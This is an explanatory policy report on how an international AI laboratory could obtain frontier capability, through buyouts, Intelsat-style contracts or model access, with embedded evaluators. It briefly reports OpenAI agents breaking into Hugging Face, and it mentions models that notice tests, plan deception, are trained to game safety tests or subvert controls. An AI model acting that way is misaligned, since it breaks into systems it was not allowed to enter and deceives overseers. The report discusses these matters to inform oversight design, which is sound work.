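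The $3 trillion would not buy every frontier AI company, either. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and xAI has merged with SpaceX, so governments would have to separate both from much larger businesses. The final price for OpenAI and Anthropic could also differ a lot from their current valuations. Owners usually want a premium for giving up control, but AI shares can fall quickly. Anthropic was briefly worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and valuing it at a different hour could have changed the compensation by $250 billion.

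The objection about price applies if the government pays full price for the companies, while the objection about the stock market applies mainly if it pays so little that shareholders are ruined. It would be hard to avoid both problems. Even a purchase at full price could hurt chip makers and cloud providers if the laboratory then bought less from them than investors expected.

Belfield's claim that Washington has little interest in owning companies now looks weaker. In 2025, the US government bought about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, without taking a seat on its board. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that President Trump raised the idea of a partnership with AI companies in June 2026. Trump later said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might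 Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $62 billion at the company's November valuation. That stake would give the public a share of the profits but not control of the company, so it would not bring OpenAI into a laboratory. Some writers, including Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, advocate full nationalisation. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against it.

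### Why people are the hardest asset to transfer

A government can buy every share in a company and still lose the company's researchers, because employees can resign. Many currently have a reason to stay because AI companies pay much of their compensation in equity, and staff who leave early usually forfeit the part they have not yet earned.

A buyout at full price could remove that reason. Anthropic's listing made thousands of employees millionaires, Gulf News reported, and its seven founders together own about 10% of the company. At the listing price, Anthropic was worth $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion including stock options, restricted stock and similar securities, according to Khaleej Times. Staff presumably hold much of the $400 billion difference. If a government bought these holdings for cash, many researchers would be rich and have no further shares to wait for. The government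 could spread the payments over several years of service, as private buyers often do, but voters might object to spending public money on bonuses for millionaires.

Strict security would exclude some researchers and deter others. Belfield refers to a five-level scale, developed by the research organisation RAND, for protecting model weights. The top two levels are needed to protect against determined states, but in 2024 no company met even the third. To reach the top levels, a laboratory might need the rules of secret government facilities, many of which require staff to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country. Such facilities may also reject anyone with close friends or family in a hostile state, because that state could threaten those people to blackmail the employee.

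Vetting can cover a person's finances, sexual preferences and drug habits. Staff may need approval to attend a conference abroad, and many have to leave their phones outside and work in cramped, windowless rooms. Belfield expects rules like these to severely affect recruitment, retention and the speed of research. An allied laboratory could ease recruitment by accepting citizens of all its members, but it would probably still exclude most Chinese researchers.

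Private companies may eventually face the same rules as the laboratory if governments decide that their models need as much protection. Belfield doubts that companies will adopt the rules voluntarily, partly because a firm that did so alone would lose staff to its competitors. American law also stops private employers from rejecting non-citizens unless the government requires them to. If every company had to follow the rules, researchers would have less reason to avoid the laboratory.

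An exclusive supply of new chips would also help the laboratory keep researchers, since anyone who wanted to train the largest models would have to work there. MAGIC relies on the same incentive. But researchers could still retire, work on smaller models or move to a country outside the agreement.

### What companies and insiders have said

In its earlier statements, OpenAI was open to joining forces with another project. Its 2018 charter said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI was less firm in a 2023 post, which raised the possibility of a government project that existing efforts might join.

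The clause may still stand, but OpenAI no longer gives it much prominence. On 26 April 2026, the company published new principles in a post by its chief executive, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). They do not mention stepping aside for another project, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. In June, OpenAI (2026) said that these principles guide its work and public policy. Willison's history of the company's documents suggests that the charter remained in place until at least late April.

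Even in full force, the clause would do little for a new international laboratory. It applies only to a project that is about to reach AGI before OpenAI does, and a laboratory that needs OpenAI's help to reach the frontier would not qualify. OpenAI could also decide that the project was not "value-aligned".

More recently, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", which is a reason not to merge the competitors. According to Il Foglio, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both called for a larger role for the state without mentioning nationalisation.

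Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, has described in more detail how companies could merge their work voluntarily. He would have them commit compute in small steps, so that no company has to take a large commercial risk at any one time. One company might allocate 1% of its compute to the project, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. Companies could also make their promises conditional, so that nobody is bound until enough others have signed.

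At first, the companies would test one another's models for dangerous flaws. Brundage expects this to create mild pressure to consolidate, because some teams and training methods will hold up better under the scrutiny than others. The companies would pool their engineers and secret methods only later. Brundage hopes that every country, including China, will eventually take part, whereas Belfield would keep China out.

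This gradual approach works better for compute than for knowledge, because a company that feels cheated can withdraw its chips but cannot take back a training method it has explained to a rival. Brundage suggests dividing the secrets among separate groups so that one leak or defection does less damage, though he worries that too much division could make the project hard for outsiders to trust. He also wants to prevent a company with its own secret project from using its votes to slow the others down. One of his ideas is to let randomly selected people make some decisions.

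Brundage thinks companies might join for prestige, for new sales or because they believe it is right. They might also see the project as protection against being nationalised or regulated out of existence. The threat of nationalisation is not very convincing if it would cost governments $3 trillion, so the pressure would probably have to come from regulation. He leaves open which results the companies could sell and which the project would give away. Investors who bought into OpenAI at $1.25 trillion would want to know this before they agreed to pool anything.

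## Hiring companies as contractors

If an international laboratory hired AI companies instead of buying them, governments would avoid spending the $3 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic would cost, and the researchers would keep their employer and their shares. But the laboratory would get only what the contract provides, rather than everything the company owns. The contract would therefore have to settle who owns the model, what the company may do with what it learns, and who pays if something goes wrong.

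The most detailed plan of this kind is Intelsat for AGI, which the philosopher William MacAskill sets out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI, published the plan, and MacAskill also posted it to an online forum as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026). He calls it work in progress, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and does not plan to take the research further. He tentatively thinks that an international AGI project is feasible and desirable, but he says in a footnote that he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem to him more likely to make AI safe. The plan is still worth examining closely because it comes with a draft treaty in plain English.

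### What the governments would buy

Nine countries would found the organisation. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later.

The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill hopes that this would give the project the breathing room that Brundage also seeks, and make companies want the job. He admits that it would also bring AGI sooner, but accepts this in exchange for more control over the process.

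The offer becomes harder to make the longer governments wait. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and doubts that governments could then raise even that much for one project, let alone $10 trillion. Governments could help in other ways, such as promising to buy chips years ahead or commissioning power plants.

Under the draft treaty, the organisation owns the intellectual property in its work, including the models. Its data centres are in the founding countries, half of them in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country have access to a kill switch. If the technology allows, the organisation also encrypts the model weights and gives each founder a part, so that nobody can use them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. A contractor would therefore be building a model it does not own on machines that others can turn off. However,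 splitting the weights protects a finished model better than one in training, because engineers need usable weights every day to train a model.

Companies could keep training smaller models for themselves. Members would require the organisation's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, and would accept checks that the new model cannot do much AI research on its own. This threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's original cap, and EFAI would need more than seven years of its promised processor time to reach it, even if its chips match the H100. EFAI could therefore continue without approval, but a frontier company that failed to win the contract would need approval to keep training frontier models.

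### Who would choose the contractor

The treaty requires a two-thirds majority for "major decisions". These include which company gets the contract and whether to transfer intellectual property, with the right to sell the results, to a private company. Deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty also require this majority.

Countries would get votes according to their equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, defined as those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could also buy part of that 23% and share in the profits, but they would get no votes.

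The text does not specify whether shares without votes still count towards the total from which the two-thirds is calculated. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing that have not joined can vote, since the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. Forethought does not work through these possibilities, so the percentages in the table are not its own calculations. They assume that shares without votes are excluded from the total.

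| Who buys the 23% | Do countries in good standing vote? | Percentage points that vote | US share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% |

If companies buy the whole 23% and the countries in good standing vote, the United States holds 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so it could choose the contractor alone. To give the United States two-thirds, companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points, or at least 12 if the countries in good standing do not vote.

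The United States might not need the companies' help. Because the 23% goes on sale in stages and unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would start with 67.5% or 77.6% of the vote and would drop below two-thirds only as other countries bought in. The organisation would presumably choose its first contractor early on, when the United States could also amend the treaty.

Counting shares without votes in the total could instead make it too easy to block the choice of a contractor. If companies hold the whole 23% and countries in good standing do not vote, the founders together have 67 points and need 66.7. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block the choice.

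MacAskill's main proposal requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, as well as two-thirds of the votes, but the draft treaty omits the founder requirement. With nine founders, the United States would need the agreement of at least five others. He says the United States should be able to decide most things but face real limits on the most important ones, so he probably left the requirement out of the treaty by mistake. Without it, the allies' influence over the contract could depend on who has bought shares.

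### How the original Intelsat used companies

In the summer of 1960, AT&T told American regulators that it planned its own global satellite system. The company already carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government objected because it did not want a monopoly and wanted a system that also reached developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. AT&T favoured medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and suited the busy routes between rich countries.

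Congress responded in 1962 by creating the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT. *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, the relevant part of the law, describes a for-profit company that is not a government agency. Telecommunications carriers could own up to half of its voting shares. AT&T, ITT, Western Union and other carriers took that half, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*, and the public held the rest. The carriers elected six of the 15 directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the US president appointed three. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not control the company even though it was a large shareholder.

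Intelsat followed in August 1964, when the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. COMSAT managed the system for all the members and, as the American member, cast the American votes. Forethought puts the initial US share at 60.1%. The annex in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61.0%, which must be right because the listed shares total 100% only with that figure. New members could dilute the founders' shares by at most 17%, which would have left the United States with 50.6%.

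Awarding a contract above $500,000 required more than that majority. COMSAT asked qualified firms for bids, evaluated them and recommended one, but members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 points had to approve the contract. If the members could not agree within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for contracts in the first phases. Because the rule set a margin above the largest member's vote, some allies always had to consent, and nobody could get around the rule by buying or selling shares. A similar rule would suit the AGI treaty better than a fixed two-thirds threshold.

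The system worked quickly. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the members signed anything, and it launched in April 1965. Intelsat covered every inhabited region by 1969. Over the years, Intelsat bought satellites from several American manufacturers, including Hughes Aircraft, TRW and Ford Aerospace, according to COMARA (2025), an association of former COMSAT staff.

The other members had two complaints about how the money was spent. COMSAT preferred to keep research in its own laboratories, and it took pressure to raise the share going to outside contracts from 13% in 1968 to 50% by 1972. Intelsat also spent 92% of its money in the United States, which by then provided 52% of the capital. Under the 1964 agreement, members were to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread the work among countries only when bids were about equally good. Such a rule sends most of the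 work to whichever country has the strongest industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have American owners, so an AGI project that hired the best bidder would probably also send most of its work to the United States.

Intelsat's members had agreed from the start to negotiate permanent arrangements later. Abbott Washburn, who took part in those talks for the United States, told an interviewer for COMSAT History that the main question was whether and how to internationalise a body run by a private American company. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect in 1973, Intelsat itself owned the satellites, which the members had previously owned jointly. Each state had one vote in an assembly, while financial shares still depended on use of the system. The new arrangements also capped the US vote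 at 40%, and COMSAT lost the management role to Intelsat's own staff by 1979.

COMSAT remained an unusual member of Intelsat. According to a US Senate report from the 106th Congress (1999–2000), the other members had begun as state-owned telephone authorities, whereas COMSAT was a publicly traded company with no government ownership. Intelsat had been losing business to domestic and regional satellites since the 1970s, and it lost more to fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to support Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

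MacAskill's plan removes one of COMSAT's conflicts of interest. COMSAT recommended contractors and then voted on its own recommendations with the largest block of votes, whereas no company would vote in Intelsat for AGI. But the plan also leaves out COMSAT's most useful function, which was to be an expert buyer that knew enough about satellites to write the specifications and judge the bids. The draft treaty has only one sentence under "management", which says that the organisation contracts one or more companies to develop AGI. Somebody would have to decide what to ask those companies for and check what they deliver, and the people best qualified to do this mostly work for the bidders.

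### What a contractor could keep

Under the 1964 agreements, a contractor had to disclose any invention that came directly out of the contracted work, and every member could use it without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system. If the contractor built one of its existing inventions into the work, members could use it on fair and reasonable terms, as far as they needed it to benefit from the new inventions.

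An international AI laboratory would need one contract clause covering the work a company does for it and another covering the intellectual property the company already owns. A frontier company would bring its training code, data and records of failed experiments, which may be worth more than any single model. The draft treaty gives the organisation the intellectual property in its own work, which clearly covers the finished model but probably not what the company brought with it. The organisation could then own an excellent model but have no right to use the methods it needs to train the next one.

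The company's existing property might also be hard to separate from the laboratory's new model. The 1964 terms did not apply to contracts that COMSAT had already signed, and COMSAT only had to use its "best efforts" to make inventions from earlier jointly financed work available to members. The simplest way for an AI laboratory to start would be to train one of the company's existing models further, but the resulting weights would contain both the company's property and the organisation's. The organisation could avoid a dispute by training from scratch, which costs more, or by first buying a permanent licence to the original model.

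The company will care most about whether it can use the results in its own products. If the contract forbids this, the company will want a very large fee, because its best engineers will spend years on something it cannot sell while its own products fall behind. If the contract allows it, taxpayers will finance research for one company on a scale its competitors cannot match. The draft treaty postpones the issue by making commercial rights a major decision. But a company cannot name a price until it knows whether it will have these rights, so the organisation would do better to decide before it asks for bids.

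Some restrictions are easier to enforce than others. The organisation can keep the weights on its own machines and look for unauthorised copies. It can also forbid distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, but would struggle to detect it. It can do little to stop engineers from using what they learned about which training methods work. A separate project team would help, especially if its members had to wait before returning to the company's own products, but the company would then be lending its best people for years.

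Intelsat gave all its members the technical information that its contracts produced, which was one of the main attractions for the Europeans. Copying this term for AGI would be dangerous, because every member would learn how to build a very dangerous system. Forethought wants strong protection against theft to stop other states from building unsafe versions.

### Laboratories that the government owns and contractors run

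The United States has another long-standing way to hire organisations for sensitive research. The Department of Energy owns the land, buildings and equipment of the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and pays outside organisations to run them. A partnership of two university systems and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, runs Los Alamos, and a subsidiary of the industrial company Honeywell runs Sandia. The contractor employs the scientists. The department approves the work, reimburses the costs and pays a management fee.

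This arrangement makes it fairly easy to replace a contractor. The University of California ran Los Alamos by itself from 1943 until 2006, when, after a series of security and management failures, the Department of Energy gave the contract to a consortium that included the university. Another group took over in 2018. Both times, the buildings, the secrets and most of the scientists stayed, and mainly the senior management changed.

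The government also bears the largest risks. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, it covers its contractors against claims from the public after a nuclear accident, up to a legal limit, even if the contractor was at fault. Without this protection, few organisations would accept the work, because no insurer could cover the worst case. The department can still cut the contractor's fee, impose certain fines or end the contract. These penalties give the contractor some reason to be careful, but it would lose far less than the accident could cost.

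| | Intelsat under the 1964 agreements | US nuclear weapons laboratories | Intelsat for AGI, draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the results? | The members jointly own the satellites | The government | The organisation owns the models |
| Who manages the work? | COMSAT | The contractor, under the department's direction | Unclear, beyond the hired companies |
| Who employs the technical staff? | COMSAT and the manufacturers | The contractor, though most staff stay when it changes | Probably the hired companies |
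| Who bears liability? | Members cannot claim from COMSAT or one another for a failed satellite | The government covers most public claims from a nuclear accident | No provision |

The draft treaty has no liability clause, which is a serious gap. The 1964 agreement dealt with satellites that stop working, which costs their owners money but harms nobody else. An AGI could injure people in countries that never joined the organisation. No sensible company would bid if the contractor had to pay for all such harm, but if the members paid for everything, the contractor would have less to lose from rushing. The nuclear arrangement is a reasonable starting point. Governments would cover catastrophic claims, and a contractor that broke the safety rules would lose its fee and perhaps its contract.

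The organisation would find it harder to copy the way the laboratories' staff move from one contractor to the next. It would own the data centres, as the Department of Energy owns its buildings. But AI researchers hold shares in their companies and have colleagues there who work on commercial models, so they would not simply move to the next contractor. The organisation could ask the winning company to put its project team into a separate subsidiary, which a successor could take over whole. The company would also charge for this, because it would lose its best team if it ever lost the contract.

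Unlike an AI company, the nuclear contractors also have no competing product, and neither does the builder of the F-35. AT&T, which ran Sandia for more than 40 years from 1949 without taking a profit, had no plans to sell nuclear weapons.

### Depending on the winner

The company that won the first contract would have a large advantage in bidding for the second, because it would know why the model worked, which experiments had failed and where the code was fragile. Intelsat could change manufacturers between generations of satellites because COMSAT kept the specifications, and because Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace also built satellites for the US government. A manufacturer that lost an Intelsat contract therefore remained in business and could bid again.

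The 10^27 threshold would weaken this protection. A frontier company that lost the bid and did not get permission for large training runs would gradually lose the experience it needed to compete. After two or three generations, only one company in the organisation's member countries might still be able to do the job. That company could then ask for almost any price, or object to safety requirements knowing that nobody could replace it.

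The treaty allows the organisation to hire two companies. Each could check the other's work, and the organisation would always have an alternative. But if they trained separate models, they would have to divide the compute, and a project planned at three times the size of its nearest rival would become two projects, each one and a half times the rival's size. Alternatively, one company could train a model and the other could test it. This would be cheaper and would keep a second company familiar with the project, although the tester would learn less about training. A third possibility is to approve a few training runs above the threshold so that companies that don't win the contract can keep their skills, but this would weaken the organisation's monopoly.

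### Would companies accept losing the bid?

A frontier AI company that loses the contract could lose the future of its main business, not just one sale as a satellite maker did, because its customers will expect better models every year and it may not be allowed to train them. That business can be large, as Anthropic's revenue of nearly $17 billion in a single quarter shows. A company that lost the contract might challenge the decision in court or ask its government to reopen it, and its investors would probably insist that it do so.

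The plan would let losing companies buy non-voting shares in the organisation. The treaty invites major companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members, a group that includes Alphabet and, since its listing in November, Anthropic. A losing company could then profit from the winner's work. Congress treated AT&T similarly, giving it shares in COMSAT in place of its own satellite network. But AT&T gave up only a planned network, and it kept its telephone business, which rented channels on the new satellites. OpenAI and Anthropic have no second business of that size. The organisation could give them one by licensing its models to all the frontier companies on equal terms, so that they competed to sell products based on the same model. Giving commercial rights only to the winner would be simpler, but the other companies would find it much harder to accept.

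Even the company that won the contract could not be sure of keeping it. Intelsat's members agreed to take the manager's role away from COMSAT after less than a decade, although COMSAT had done the job well. A frontier AI company would want compensation if the same thing happened to it.

### How satellites differ from AGI

Forethought's history of Intelsat compares AI with satellite communications. The AI market is already worth more than $600 billion, compared with about $23 billion for satellite communications, according to the estimates cited there. AGI would also matter more to the armed forces, which could make the United States reluctant to share it. But while the United States could have built the satellites alone, it depends on allies for chips and chip-making machines, so those allies could bargain for better terms. Forethought concludes that these differences do not undermine the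 comparison and that some of them strengthen it.

For the contractor model, the most important difference between early communications satellites and AI is the government's involvement. The US government had developed much of the early satellite technology. It also controlled every American launcher, so companies could do nothing when it barred American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat in 1965. Today private companies own nearly all the advanced AI chips and know best how to use them. A government hiring a frontier company would need chips and expertise it cannot provide for itself, while the company could manage without the government's money.

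A safe AGI is also harder to specify in a contract than a satellite. A satellite buyer can state how many telephone calls the satellite must carry and how long it must last, and can see soon after launch whether it works. Nobody can yet write an equivalent specification for a safe AGI. The organisation could make payment depend on safety tests, but the contractor would then have a reason to train the model to pass those tests, which would not necessarily make it safe. This is another argument for an expert buyer like COMSAT, with its own staff inside the project during training.

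Finally, the allies might not be able to correct a bad bargain later. They accepted American dominance of Intelsat in 1964 partly because they expected, correctly, to have a stronger position in the permanent negotiations. MacAskill's treaty is also interim, lasting until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* presents a rival proposal, based on shareholding, as more practical than the Intelsat model if AGI comes soon. In that case, the interim period will include the development of AGI, its first uses and possibly superintelligence. The terms of the first contract would then matter far more than COMSAT's did, and the allies should insist on the founders' missing vote before anyone signs it.

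## Companies as suppliers of models and access

A laboratory that only needs to use frontier models can avoid the hardest parts of a development contract, because the company has already trained the models for its own customers. The two sides still have to agree on how much of each model the laboratory may examine and when the company may withdraw access.

### Two bodies that would rely on companies' models

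*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI Safety Project that would bring together leading researchers and engineers to work on technical ways of reducing AI's risks. The Project would give them computing power and advanced models, which it would get by agreement with the developers. The paper compares the Project with CERN, but CERN owns its accelerators, whereas the Project would depend on private firms for the models it studies.

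The Frontier AI Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues would be a public-private partnership that brings advanced AI to societies the market serves badly. It could buy access from frontier companies or pay them to develop suitable models, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries. Ho and colleagues think the market may fall short because commercial models work poorly in some languages, cost too much, or come without the deep access that local developers need. Companies hold back deep access partly because they fear others will imitate their models. A bulk contract can lower the price but would not address that fear, and passing access on to dozens of countries could increase it.

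More speculatively, the Collaborative could offer access as a reward to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The reward would have to be dependable, because a government that gave up a weapons programme in exchange for a model would want to know that a company could not later take the model away.

Ho and colleagues doubt both ideas. The Safety Project might not get good enough access to models, and it might not justify drawing safety researchers away from the companies. The Collaborative could spread dangerous technology along with the useful kind. It might also do little for poor countries, which often lack the infrastructure and training to use AI even when they have access to it.

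Several of the 11 co-authors worked for likely suppliers. Three were at Google DeepMind, Brundage was at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was also an independent contractor for OpenAI. These ties are a reason to be careful with a scheme that leaves the companies' ownership untouched. But the paper also discusses an international body that might monitor compliance with safety rules, perhaps by inspecting large data centres, and companies would not obviously want such monitoring.

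Chatham House also concluded that a safety laboratory would need privileged access to companies' models. It thinks an international body could test models from several companies side by side, which no company can do. But the body would learn of companies' own safety findings late, even if the companies published them.

### What each level of access allows

Anyone can use a model's public interface by typing questions or connecting a program to it. This is enough to measure accuracy, robustness and bias, including in languages the company has neglected. However, the company can change or retire the model at any time, so researchers may not be able to repeat an experiment. The company's main risk is distillation, in which someone trains another model on the output of the company's model. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's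 *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

Versions without safeguards show what a model can do. If the public version refuses to help design a pathogen, a tester cannot tell whether it is unable to help or only trained to refuse. Comparing the two versions also shows how much protection the safeguards add. Sharing the version without safeguards is dangerous for the company, because it is the version a criminal would most want, and a single stolen password could be enough to gain access to it.

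Access to a model's internal reasoning and training data helps explain why it behaves as it does. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the raw text may show that a model has noticed it is being tested or is planning to deceive someone. Training records and intermediate versions of the model can show when bad behaviour began and what rewarded it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, because it arose much earlier in development. But these records also contain trade secrets. Competitors could use raw reasoning to train their own models, a practice called distillation, and training data could become evidence in a copyright case.

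A laboratory that holds a model's full weights can study its internal workings, retrain it to test how easily its safeguards can be removed, and repeat the work years later without anyone's permission. This form of access is the riskiest for the company because it cannot recall a copy. Chatham House reports a concern that researchers may need to copy a model to design good tests for it, which could let the model spread before anyone has tested it adequately. It adds that research on models' inner workings may not need the latest models. A laboratory could therefore hold the weights of older models, which are worth less to a thief, and examine the newest ones on the company's premises.

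Researchers who work on a company's premises can see material without being able to take it away. This makes companies more willing to show sensitive material, but the companies still control the building, the computers and who may visit.

### What companies have granted so far

Government institutes have tested some frontier models before release since 2024. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and its British counterpart, now called the UK AI Security Institute, then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that October. The companies took part voluntarily, and the agreements gave neither institute the power to stop a release.

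In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and let independent evaluators work inside the companies. Amodei made Anthropic's promise in an essay, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture is an awkward choice for an independent evaluator because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should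 have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is a more convincing choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The six-person team has company hardware and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

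OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

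The table compares three of these arrangements. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's access, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a thread that gives its publication terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Agreed models and periods, with code, training results, reasoning and intermediate versions | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with raw reasoning and selected tests |
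| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it considers too risky, too hard to provide or a trade secret | Anything beyond the agreed access |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Narrowly defined details; METR can publicly question the cuts | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

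Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the whole programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen access over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it does not meet the pledge. He is right about the pledge's wording, since an employee does not need approval to talk to a colleague.

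One of Apollo's conditions would weaken interviews even if OpenAI allowed more of them. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can only report that refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

An international laboratory could copy the better terms of Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI. Transluce will publish what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, which reveals none of the company's secrets and makes an unreasonable refusal embarrassing. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a worse precedent, because a company may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them. Transluce is allowed to give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An international laboratory would need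 a similar right to report in confidence to its member governments.

An international laboratory would also need to settle who approves its staff. OpenAI can screen Transluce's people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If it could screen the laboratory's staff in the same way, it might in effect decide which member countries' citizens could work on frontier models.

### How a supplier can withdraw: the Cursor case

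A dispute over the coding tool Cursor shows how quickly access to models can become uncertain. Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November.

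OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and it did so without accusing Cursor of a breach. OpenAI said it could not trust the new owner because Musk's companies had broken its terms before. It gave 76 days' notice, the maximum under the contract, but said it would supply no new models during that period.

Cursor was well protected against losing access to OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also connect their own OpenAI accounts or reach the models through cloud companies such as Microsoft, and Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor.

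The cut-off did not happen. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reported that OpenAI extended the access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. On 2 December, OpenAI made a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported that the deal has stronger rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company has published those rules or the price, and OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind.

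The outcome is less reassuring for a laboratory than for Cursor's users. SpaceX was a large customer with something to offer in return, while a safety laboratory buys little and may publish unwelcome results. For a laboratory, the equivalent of a change of ownership could be admitting a new member state that the company or its government distrusts. Losing access to future models would also hurt a safety laboratory immediately, even if it kept the old ones, because it most needs to test the newest models.

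### Clauses that could limit the supplier's power

A treaty could include a duty to provide access to models. Because treaties bind states, each member would have to pass a law requiring the frontier companies on its territory to comply. The duty would reach American companies directly only if the United States joined. If it did not, the other members could make access a condition of selling AI in their markets, but they would have to be willing to lose the products of any company that refused.

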